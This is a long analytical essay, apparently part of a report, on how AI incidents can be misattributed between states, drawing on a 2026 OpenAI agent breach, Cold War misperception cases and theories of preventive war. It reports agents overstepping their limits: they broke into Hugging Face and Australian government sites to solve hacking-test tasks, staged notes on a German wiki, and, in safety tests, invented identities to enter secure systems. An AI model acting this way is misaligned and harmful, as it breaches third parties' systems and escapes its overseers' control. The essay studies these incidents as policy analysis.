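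Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand more of the facts, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

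The government's review of the affair produced 18 recommendations on November 10, and the government accepted all of them. The published text tells officials to "consider" compulsory reporting with a deadline, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) shows, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that it creates no new duty. This is weaker than what CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported, which was that companies would have to report such incidents immediately. The review also asked for options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

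OpenAI will probably face no penalty. Albanese later called the hack minor, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### What a victim can work out alone

Investigators trying to attribute an ordinary cyberattack start with the traces on the victim's machines: when the intruder arrived, what it did, which accounts it used and where its traffic came from. Hugging Face could tell from the speed and number of actions that software was running the attack, but not who owned the software. A government can rent the same model as a criminal, or download an open one and run it privately.

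An intruder's route can mislead investigators. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went through other people's accounts on outside services. In the Australian case, the trail may lead through Germany. *Australia probes OpenAI over AI agent health site breach* (The Paypers) cites a report by the broadcaster ABC that agents had used a German wiki as a staging ground and left notes there, including one about getting data from the Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI did not say whether the incidents were connected. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had kept quiet about the wiki for weeks. An Australian investigator who had traced the agents only to the German wiki might have asked Berlin for help and lost more time.

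Motive is even harder to establish, because an agent searching for an answer does many of the same things as a spy, such as collecting passwords, moving between machines and copying private files. At Hugging Face, the agents were looking for material for a hacking test, which a rival AI company might also want to steal. According to Open Forum's *Running amok*, Hugging Face first suspected a deliberate attack by a leading AI laboratory, presumably a Chinese one. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later joked that they had been right about the laboratory.

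Real attacks also give officials good reason to assume that a new break-in is deliberate. In late November an AI-enabled cyberattack locked British benefit claimants out of online government services. Britain's cyber centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026).

### What only the company can prove

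Once OpenAI knew where to look, it could match its records to Hugging Face's within a day, which established whose agents were responsible for the break-in. Showing that nobody at OpenAI had wanted the break-in required different evidence: the agents' instructions, the test they were running and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

This evidence is fairly persuasive. In one passage, an agent noted that it was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized". The agents also focused on tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, which made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks but 93 percent of those the agents discussed with one another. This suggests that they broke into the company mainly to get past the hardest tasks, which is an unlikely motive for a spy.

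Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, disputes that the agent went rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. This is an awkward defence to offer a foreign government, because it means the company asked for hacking and only the choice of victim was a mistake.

All these records belong to the company, which could select or alter them before sharing them. OpenAI reduced that problem by bringing in the security firm CrowdStrike and letting the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine the models' behaviour. These checks may reassure American readers more than a government that distrusts the United States, since the company and its reviewers are all American. Such a government would probably want to see the raw logs. OpenAI would have strong reasons to refuse, since the logs reveal how an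 unreleased model works.

### How delay changes the reading

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten AI break-ins of unknown origin is an accident. In 70 percent of accidents, the company owns up within a week. Hostile intruders send a false confession in only 1 percent of cases. If a confession arrives in the first week, then:

P(accident | confession) = (0.70 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 0.89

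A week of silence lowers the probability of an accident from 10 percent to about 3 percent. If the victim then announces the break-in and a company calls it an accident, the claim is much weaker evidence than it would have been earlier, because a spy who expects to be caught has a reason to say the same thing. If 70 percent of companies that had stayed silent after an accident would make that claim at this point, and 30 percent of hostile intruders would too, the probability rises only to about 7 percent.

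OpenAI confessed to Hugging Face after the victim had gone public, and people still believed it, partly because the evidence matched and partly because OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent such an embarrassing story. In Australia the delay was far longer, but the company spoke before the victim had found anything, which made its account easier to believe. Kwon's lesson about partial information is therefore sound even if the first message contains mistakes. A company can send a short note saying "this may have been our system" before anyone understands the cause.

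Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it would notify the authorities within days of detecting such activity. Notification could still come late if detection is slow, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Australian breach in its own records.

### What international law asks of the company's home state

*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, an Australian Army research paper, observes that states agree international law applies to their actions in cyberspace but still disagree about how. When a company's agent commits a breach, the first dispute is whether the act counts as the state's own. Lawyers call this attribution, a word also used for the separate task of finding out who did it.

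A state is not normally responsible for a private company's conduct. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility make exceptions, mainly for companies that exercise governmental authority, act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, or do something that the state later adopts as its own. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in 1986, when it held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Nicaraguan contra rebels did, although it had financed, trained and equipped them. Washington's voluntary arrangements with OpenAI fall far short of that test.

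American agencies run classified tests of models' cyber skills. If an agent escaped from one of these tests, the testing agency's conduct would be the state's conduct, even if no official intended the result, because the agency is part of the state. Lawyers disagree about how far an honest mistake would excuse the state.

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop harm by private parties, under the principle of due diligence. In one of the oldest cases, fumes from a company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, accidentally damaged land across the border in Washington State, and an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, without finding that Albania had laid them. The court said that a state must not knowingly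 let others use its territory to violate other states' rights.

France, Germany and the Netherlands consider due diligence a binding duty in cyberspace. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, and Britain have not accepted this. Lawyers who accept the duty disagree about what it requires. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought a state had to act against harm it knew about but did not have to take general preventive measures. Others argue from cases like Trail that a state must supervise dangerous activities beforehand. On the narrower view, the United States probably owed Australia nothing in June, when even OpenAI did not know about the breach. On the broader view, it would have to explain why no American rule required OpenAI to contain its tests. Since July, Washington would find it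 harder to say that it could not have foreseen such an accident.

In any case, the harm may have been too slight for due diligence to apply. The *Tallinn Manual* applies it only to operations with serious adverse consequences for another state, and reading health statistics hardly qualifies. France regards unauthorised entry into its government systems as a breach of sovereignty, but Britain recognises no separate rule against such entry. On the British view, a foreign spy agency could probably have entered the Medicare portal in the same way without breaking international law.

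A state whose systems are broken into may take countermeasures, which are temporary, reversible steps that would otherwise be illegal, only against another state that has broken its obligations. Except in urgent cases, it must first give notice and offer to negotiate, which is impractical at the speed of a cyberattack, according to the World Economic Forum's *International law cannot keep up with cyber-criminals* (2019). The requirement looks more useful when the intruder may be an AI agent that got out of control during a company's test. Notice gives the other government a chance to call the company, and a state that misjudges the intrusion and retaliates risks breaking the law itself.

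### A thought experiment: the same breach between rivals

This scenario is hypothetical. Suppose the agent had entered a Chinese health statistics portal instead of an Australian one, and OpenAI had found the breach in August.

The company might not have emailed anyone in Beijing. Its lawyers would probably have asked Washington first, and some officials would have objected that a warning would reveal to China what an unreleased model could do. Others would have wanted to tell Beijing quickly, before it found the intrusion itself. There is no settled duty to notify another state, so that argument could easily have lasted longer than OpenAI's own month-long delay.

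China's security services might meanwhile have found the test file. They would have known that OpenAI shows its models to American officials and that the NSA's job includes breaking into foreign networks. An OpenAI statement about a research task on medical spending would have sounded to them like a cover story. Australia had the same statement but could check it with people it trusted, and Albanese could raise it with Altman directly. A Chinese leader would have had much less reason to accept the company's answer.

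Even so, most likely very little would have happened, because rival states break into each other's systems all the time and health statistics are not worth a crisis. China would probably have treated the break-in as one more case of American spying, repaired the portal and perhaps complained in public.

The target and the timing could change that. During a confrontation over Taiwan, an agent researching shipping costs might get into a Chinese port's control system and create a test file there. Chinese officials could reasonably see the file as preparation for an attack. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise were similarly ready to treat an attack they blamed on China as an act of war. The officials might have only hours to decide what the file meant. In Australia, where there was no crisis and the two governments were friendly, the company's own explanation took nine days to get from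 a public mailbox to the prime minister's office.

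## How a rival state can misread an alarm

Officials who find a foreign test file in a port's control system will rely heavily on their existing beliefs about the country it came from when deciding what it means. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis used diplomatic history and experimental psychology to study how such judgements go wrong. Three of the errors he described matter most for an AI alarm.

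The first mistake a rival can make is to see an accident as a plan. Leaders know about the confusion inside their own government but see only its results in another, so mistakes, quarrels between departments and decisions by junior staff can look from abroad like moves in a strategy. For example, Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general training, but a foreign analyst who assumed that American companies follow government orders might suspect a weapons project. Different parts of the government were acting at cross purposes when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn in June, but the withdrawal would have looked even more deliberate, as if Washington had taken its best cyber weapon out of public view.

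Leaders also fit new facts to old beliefs. Jervis did not think this was simply irrational, because nobody can make sense of hundreds of ambiguous reports without some theory of what the other side wants. But someone who holds a theory strongly enough can make any evidence fit it. Two analysts could read the calmer of the two American encryption statements of December 2 differently without either changing their mind. One who already believed that the NSA could read everyone's messages could take it for a cover-up, and one who thought Americans always exaggerate could take it for an admission.

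The third error is failing to see how one's own defensive steps look from outside. Leaders who mean no harm tend to assume that their rivals know this, so when a rival reacts with alarm, they conclude that it must be planning something. The NSA wanted AI companies to pause their work on encryption partly so that China could not steal it. To Beijing, a sudden halt in publications in one branch of mathematics and talk of security clearances could look like the start of a secret programme, as the missing fission papers did to Flerov.

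Jervis also warned about the opposite mistake. In 1938 Britain treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances, and its concessions encouraged him. Reassurance can tempt an aggressive rival that threats might deter, but threats can also frighten a nervous rival into arming when reassurance could have calmed it. Officials can know about both errors and still not know which one they are making.

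### The Soviet watch for a nuclear attack

In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its senior officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He announced that the KGB and Soviet military intelligence would work together to detect the preparations. The programme was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

The fear had some basis. Stalin had ignored warnings of the German invasion in June 1941, and Soviet leaders remembered the result. The United States was also about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, from where they could reach Soviet territory in minutes.

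In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its London station a list of signs to watch. We know about it from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for British intelligence and later published the instructions. The signs included these:

| Sign | Why Moscow watched for it | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lights on late and more cars than usual at ministries | Staff might be preparing for war | A budget deadline, or the cleaners |
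| A drive to collect blood, or higher prices for it | Hospitals would need blood for the wounded | A routine appeal for donors |
| Contacts between officials and leaders of churches and banks | Moscow thought the government would warn them early | Ordinary meetings |
| Unusual movements by senior officials and their families | They might be leaving for shelters | Holidays or official travel |

The people who designed the system told officers to watch the price paid to blood donors, but British donors were unpaid. The mistake shows how little the designers knew about normal life in the country they were watching. Officers also needed a record of how many windows were usually lit on a Tuesday night to tell whether the number on a particular Tuesday was high.

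The list had also grown to 292 indicators by the mid-1980s, according to a KGB catalogue that survived in East German files. Suppose each indicator had a 1 percent chance of going off for innocent reasons in a peaceful week, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would go off is 1 − 0.99<sup>292</sup>, or about 95 percent, and on average about three would. A headquarters that wanted to find signs of war could then find some almost every week.

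The incentives made this worse. Gordievsky says his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming, but none of them wanted to risk his career by telling Moscow so. Headquarters considered reporting signs of an attack their most important job, and an officer who kept reporting none could look lazy. So they sent alarming reports that they did not believe, which alarmed headquarters and led it to ask for more.

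In the earlier worked example, one alarm raised a 2 percent suspicion to about 25 percent. If observers expect praise for alarms, and this pushes the hit rate from 80 to 90 percent and the false alarm rate from 5 to 40 percent, the same alarm should raise the suspicion only to about 4 percent. But a headquarters that does not know its observers report differently will still raise it to about 25 percent.

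The KGB also used a computer model that combined about 40,000 weighted facts to compare Soviet with American strength. By 1984 it put the Soviet Union at 45 percent of the American level, when its designers thought the country needed at least 60 percent to be safe. This may well have reflected Soviet decline fairly, but the model made it easy to mistake Soviet weakness for evidence that the United States was about to attack.

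An AI version of RYaN would be easy to build. Its indicators might include late-night power use at a data centre, a rush of software fixes, executives visiting the White House and mathematicians who stop answering their email. Each of these happened, or plausibly happened, in the United States in 2026, and each has several possible causes.

### Able Archer

The autumn of 1983 was a bad time for an ambiguous military exercise. On September 1, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. On September 26, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill.

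From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO staff in Western Europe held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. They practised requesting and authorising nuclear strikes but fired nothing. NATO ran the exercise every year, but the 1983 version had new features, including a different message format and periods of radio silence.

During the exercise, the Soviet air force put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Gordievsky says KGB headquarters also sent its European stations an urgent telegram that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. It offered two explanations: the Americans were nervous after the October bombing of their Marine barracks in Beirut, or they had begun preparing for a first strike.

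Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised his commander not to raise the American alert. He didn't know how frightened the Soviets might be. If he had recommended a higher alert, Soviet officers would have seen American forces getting ready for war during a nuclear war exercise, and could easily have missed that their own alert was the cause.

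The same loop could occur with AI. Suppose an American company locks down its laboratory after an internal alarm, and a Chinese company copies the measures as a precaution against sabotage. American analysts might then take the Chinese lockdown as evidence of a hidden Chinese breakthrough, when it was only a response to the American lockdown.

### How close it came

American intelligence agencies judged in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed the evidence in 1990 and disagreed. In a report declassified in 2015, the board concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". It thought some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer an attack launched under cover of the exercise. It called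 Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

Simon Miles, a historian at Duke University, rejects this account in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He found in the archives of the Soviet Union's former Warsaw Pact allies that their observers knew Able Archer from earlier years and had watched it quite calmly. Miles also argues that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983. KGB officers were already collecting signs, but the system for turning them into a warning did not yet work.

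The two sides rely on different kinds of evidence. The board had intelligence on what Soviet aircraft did and inferred from it what Soviet leaders believed. Miles has records of what officials in Soviet-allied countries wrote at the time, but the most sensitive discussions in Moscow may not appear in those countries' archives. Gordievsky is a good source on the telegrams that reached London but a much weaker one on what Andropov thought. The alert seems well established, but nobody has produced a document showing that Soviet leaders expected an attack that week.

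Able Archer therefore does not prove that a misread exercise nearly caused a nuclear war. But RYaN was flawed even if Miles is right about everything. The KGB spent years collecting signs that could not distinguish peace from preparation for war, and the officers who collected them had good reason not to say so.

### The missile gap

American officials made a different error a generation earlier, when they thought their rival was ahead. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead. American analysts soon forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, far more than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

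As late as June 1961, the United States officially estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for these missiles. In September, after analysts had studied photographs from the new Corona satellites, it lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, fewer than the United States had.

The error lasted partly because analysts could estimate how many missiles Soviet factories were able to build, but not how many they had built, and assumed Moscow would build as fast as it could. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, also argued for the highest estimates. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages, and many Americans believed him.

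Kennedy had already asked Congress to speed up American missile programmes in March 1961, before the estimate of a Soviet lead collapsed. The false estimate thus helped to produce a real American lead, which many historians think was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. That led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

All three causes could recur with AI. A count of a rival's chips measures what the rival could train. Companies that want cheap power or looser rules gain from a frightening estimate of the competition. A developer that is behind may exaggerate its abilities to attract money or deter an attack. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that if China led in AI, nothing else would matter, and that even America's huge defence budget would not make up for it, according to *中国商务部：蒸馏是AI领域通行做法 不应被政治化* in the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报. An official who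 believes this has a reason to act on weak evidence of a Chinese lead. Satellite photography ended the missile gap, but it cannot show a model's abilities.

### What Beijing made of the year's "warning shots"

Chinese policymakers worried mostly about immediate harms from AI, such as deepfakes and dangers to children, until the newest models showed their skill at hacking, according to *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report from September 20, 2026, carried by Hürriyet Daily News. One shock came from California, where a few programmers announced that they had created a worm, or self-spreading program, with the help of AI. They said it could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, the app that much of China uses for messages and payments.

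The clearest official statement came a week before, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks from AI in the magazine *China Cyberspace*. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 published long extracts in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). Chen put the risk to political security first, meaning the use of fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and turn people against the government.

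Chen put cyberattacks second, writing that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new stage in which AI finds flaws on an industrial scale and fights other AI. He wrote that some countries and organisations can now find flaws in bulk, link them into a route of attack and carry out complex break-ins, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

He described these models as products of American technology companies, not as government weapons, so on this point he avoided the first of Jervis's errors, at least in public. He was harsher about export controls. Without naming the United States, he accused "relevant countries" of using national security as a pretext to keep others from advanced technology and split the world's AI supply chains. Many American officials see the same controls as protection against the dangers that Chen listed second.

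Chen also called for better monitoring and early warning of AI risks and closer study of where the technology is heading, according to 联合早报's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. China may therefore be building its own trip wires. Outsiders don't know what these would monitor, or whether Chen's officers will feel as awkward about reporting nothing as Gordievsky's colleagues did.

The Financial Times called the article the ministry's first public statement on AI, according to *Amenință direct securitatea noastră*, Antena 3's Romanian summary. The newspaper's sources, who included regulators, diplomats and academics, said that progress at Anthropic and OpenAI had made Beijing more worried about its weak cyber defences. Chinese officials had raised AI safety in talks with Americans and warned Washington not to ban Chinese open models. But Chen did not mention human extinction or ask Chinese companies to slow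 down.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that same weekend asking the industry to slow down. Global Times replied that Amodei had commercial motives and was turning a shared problem into a contest that only one side could win. The charge had some basis. Amodei has also backed limits on chip exports and wants to slow China's progress enough to widen the American lead, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. A rival will find it hard to trust a call for everyone to slow down when it comes from someone who also wants his own side further ahead. It is unclear whether China's leaders share the newspaper's suspicion.

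### A new American name for AI

On September 22, President Trump announced that his administration would now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία* describes an email, obtained by the Associated Press, in which the State Department told diplomats to use the term in all communications. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios referred to "superintelligence, formerly known as AI" at the UN Security Council.

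The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "superintelligence" in a 1998 paper, and researchers still use the word for machines that nobody has yet built. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction use it for the capability that would justify sabotage, but an American official can now also use it for the software that sorts a department's mail.

China's documented response was mild. Xinhua reported in *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) that a foreign ministry spokesperson said China respected the American choice of term and the two sides could seek consensus as the technology developed. Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had seemed to like the name. China neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. Xi's interpreters kept saying "artificial intelligence".

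At least one Chinese scholar, Jiang Yuhao, reached a less alarming conclusion. He argued in a policy journal that giving AI a new name does not fix its failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Chen warned of a technology powerful enough to threaten the state, while Jiang described one that had disappointed most businesses. An American analyst who quoted either of them as "the Chinese view" would mistake one of many opinions for a consensus.

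There is no sign that anyone in Beijing mistook the name change for news of a breakthrough, and most officials there probably saw it as branding. The danger would come later, if an analyst misread an intercepted fragment of text. In 2025, a Chinese analyst who intercepted the sentence "our superintelligence passed the test" would have had good reason to raise the alarm. Since September 2026, the same sentence could refer to an ordinary product. The word is now almost useless as an indicator, but an analyst who had not kept up with American usage could still raise the alarm. Trump's order of September 29 gave regulators 60 days to define the term, according to ChinaTechNews. A narrow definition would help only if officials then stopped using the word for everything else.

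### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, using intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around restrictions on Chinese users. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development.

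The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware. They don't claim it gave the orders, but readers can easily miss the difference, especially if they already assume that Chinese companies do what the state wants.

The agencies did not fully explain some details. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after the original versions of both. The agencies may have meant later updates with the same names. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable 5 had been on public sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot released K3. This is possible because a developer can add such data late in training, but it is a short time to collect so much data. Neither point disproves the main charge, but both would help a Chinese official who wanted to dismiss it.

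Within a day, China's foreign ministry dismissed the US accusation that Chinese AI companies had distilled American companies' models. The spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the report but that China's AI was the result of its own scientific self-reliance, according to 凤凰网's *美国指责中国AI公司蒸馏美企，外交部回应* (2026). Her reply is a clear example of fitting a fact to a belief, though answering such questions is also her job.

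The Commerce Ministry gave a fuller reply, which 千龙网's *商务部回应美方所谓AI蒸馏指控* (2026) prints in full. The ministry said the accusation had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral and common technique, and said American companies' own reports show them distilling Chinese models. It objected to security agencies intervening in what it considers a commercial matter, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the charge to hold back Chinese companies. It did not deny that the six companies had trained on American outputs.

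The ministry has a point that distillation can be legitimate, and the American agencies accept this too. The agencies object to false accounts, disguised traffic and broken terms of use, but the ministry mostly did not address these complaints and instead attacked the terms as unfair. The two governments were therefore arguing about somewhat different issues. 联合早报's *中国外交部：中美都是AI大国 应加强合作* notes that the charge came only weeks before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington, which gave Chinese officials another reason to look for a political motive.

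If American officials are convinced that Chinese companies mainly copy, they will tend to attribute a sudden Chinese advance to copying. They could then miss an independent discovery, as they missed the progress behind DeepSeek's R1.

One of the agencies' recommendations could also make China's view of American AI less accurate. They advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to users they suspect of distillation. This may protect the companies' work, but Chinese analysts assessing the latest American model may reach it through the same intermediaries as those users and get deliberately weakened answers. They might then underrate the model. If they learned about the alterations, they would have to wonder what else the Americans were hiding, and might overrate it.

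### What American experts assume about Chinese secrecy

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that the absence of public discoveries "should not provide comfort", because a state would hide any breakthrough that gave it a strategic advantage. All three authors worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They are right that silence proves little, but the argument becomes dangerous when analysts count silence as a sign of a breakthrough. China could then do nothing to reassure them, because they would take a published discovery as a sign of strength and silence as a sign that China was hiding something.

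Generous and colleagues also contrast slow American adoption with the "tight integration" they see between AI companies and the armed forces in China. There is evidence of close ties, but Jervis would have expected Americans to overstate them. Chinese commentators say much the same about American companies.

The paper's main proposal is a large programme at the national laboratories to find out what threats AI could create. The reasoning is that nobody can predict what 100,000 AI agents might discover without trying it. This makes sense as defence, but it would also mean government weapons scientists using huge amounts of computing to look for new ways to defeat military systems. Chinese intelligence could reasonably call that a weapons programme.

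Uncertainty about AI makes an alarm easier to misread. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior American security experts, none of whom felt able to predict how AI would change relations between states. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said that decision makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. An official who can't assess a technical claim will probably rely on their opinion of the country that made it.

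### Britain and China in November

In its annual review, published on November 3, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that by 2028 China, Russia and other states would very probably use AI routinely in cyber operations. It also said that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against critical infrastructure and was the country best placed to do so, according to The Standard's *Beijing says UK cybersecurity report 'smears' China*, an AFP report.

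British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 90 percent, which few readers abroad know. AFP's opening sentence rephrased the judgement as Beijing "likely intending to carry out" such operations, which sounds less certain but more like a plan already under way. Most of the review was about Britain's own weaknesses. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* quotes the review's statement that AI revealed these weaknesses but did not create them, and notes that most successful attacks still use known flaws and poor passwords.

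Mao Ning answered the next day that Britain was pouring the "new wine" of suppressing China's AI development into the "old bottle" of cyberattacks, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). She called the British language speculative and said that the United Nations should write new rules. Her complaint about evidence is fair as far as the published text goes, since the centre did not show how it had judged China's intent. Beijing does not trust the centre, and other readers have to decide whether they do, because an intelligence agency can rarely explain such a judgement without exposing its sources.

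The day before, Xiao Xinguang, an expert from the Chinese security company Antiy, had told Global Times (*UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*) that Western countries were the ones turning AI into a weapon, and that Britain wanted to keep its own ability to attack while denying other countries the means to deter it. To support this, the newspaper cited a June Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. One source in that report said the model would be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran.

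Xiao is guessing at Britain's motive, but any Chinese analyst would take the report about the NSA seriously. The British centre also had facts to draw on, after years of break-ins that it blames on China. Each side could describe the other's preparations accurately and still be wrong about the reason for them.

Global Times also cited Britain's AI Security Institute, which had disclosed in August that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions during its tests. One invented online identities to get into secure systems. The institute published this as a warning, but Xiao took it as evidence that Western institutions had discovered these abilities first and then blamed China for them.

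## When a suspected lead becomes a reason to sabotage or attack

A government that thinks a rival has made a hidden breakthrough can speed up its own research, repair its networks, ask for talks or use force. A preventive attack uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and it can be a cyberattack or sabotage as well as a missile strike. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker expects the other side to strike very soon and wants to strike first. Pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually isn't, as the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Training a better model in secret is not an attack on anyone, so sabotaging a rival for doing it would normally be preventive.

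### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

War harms both sides, so it is puzzling that sensible governments don't settle their disputes first. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains that if a strong state has an 80 percent chance of beating a weak one, both would do better to divide whatever they are fighting over roughly 80 to 20. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon showed that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions, and found essentially two things that could stop rational leaders from reaching it.

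One reason a suspected lead can prompt sabotage or an attack is private information. Each state knows its own strength better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate it, as Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles. AI makes this problem harder to solve, because a state that proves its model can break into a system also shows its rival what to repair.

The other is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because nobody will be able to hold it to the promise once it is strong. Its leaders may be sincere, but they may later change their minds or lose office.

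An invented example shows how this can lead to war. States A and B have 100 units of wealth to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war costs each side 10, and if they fight this year, the winner takes both years' wealth. A has a 70 percent chance of winning now, but B is about to acquire a powerful AI system that will reduce A's chance to 20 percent next year. A war next year would be worth only 10 to A (20 percent of 100, minus the cost of 10), so B could keep the peace then by offering A just 10.

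| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 130 | 50 |
| B gives A everything this year and keeps a promise of 35 next year | 135 | 65 |
| B gives A everything this year but offers only 10 next year | 110 | 90 |

Both states prefer the second outcome to war. But A can see that B will have no reason to hand over 35 next year when 10 will be enough. Even if B gives up everything it has today, A expects to end up with only 110. It expects 130 from attacking, so it attacks.

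The size and speed of the shift matter a great deal. If A's chance of winning fell only from 70 to 60 percent, B would have to offer 50 next year, and A could get up to 150 by waiting. Powell (2006) argued that the same basic mechanism underlies the different kinds of commitment problem Fearon described, including preventive war and pre-emptive attack.

The LessWrong essay applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it, mainly because of the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The argument depends on how much power such a system would give its owner.

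### Hidden programmes and the invasion of Iraq

In Fearon's argument, both sides can see the shift in power coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examine what happens when they can't. They start by observing that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state can choose not to make.

If states could see perfectly whether a rival was investing in a decisive weapon, there would be no war. A state would know that its rivals would attack before the weapon was ready, so it would not start building one. But if a programme might stay hidden, a state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only when it is too late for anyone to interfere. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. A state with no programme can therefore become the victim of a preventive war even though both sides have acted rationally.

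In a reply on The Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, the political scientist David Lake calls time lag this model's key innovation. A new weapons programme takes time to change the military balance, and the rival can attack before it does. Attacking becomes more tempting when war would bring smaller losses, when the rival is less sure what the programme contains and when force is more likely to end the programme.

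Debs and Monteiro's main case is Iraq. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. Investigators later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Debs and Monteiro argue that Washington went to war because it could not be sure what Iraq was doing and expected to lose little by fighting. They reject the common explanation that the war resulted from misperception or other irrational behaviour.

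Lake has argued that biased judgement played a large part in the Iraq War, and that American officials gave too little thought to the cost of governing the country afterwards. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman also writes in *War and Chance* that officials overestimated the chance that Saddam was pursuing weapons of mass destruction. He adds that the most important judgements in international politics tend to be the most subjective.

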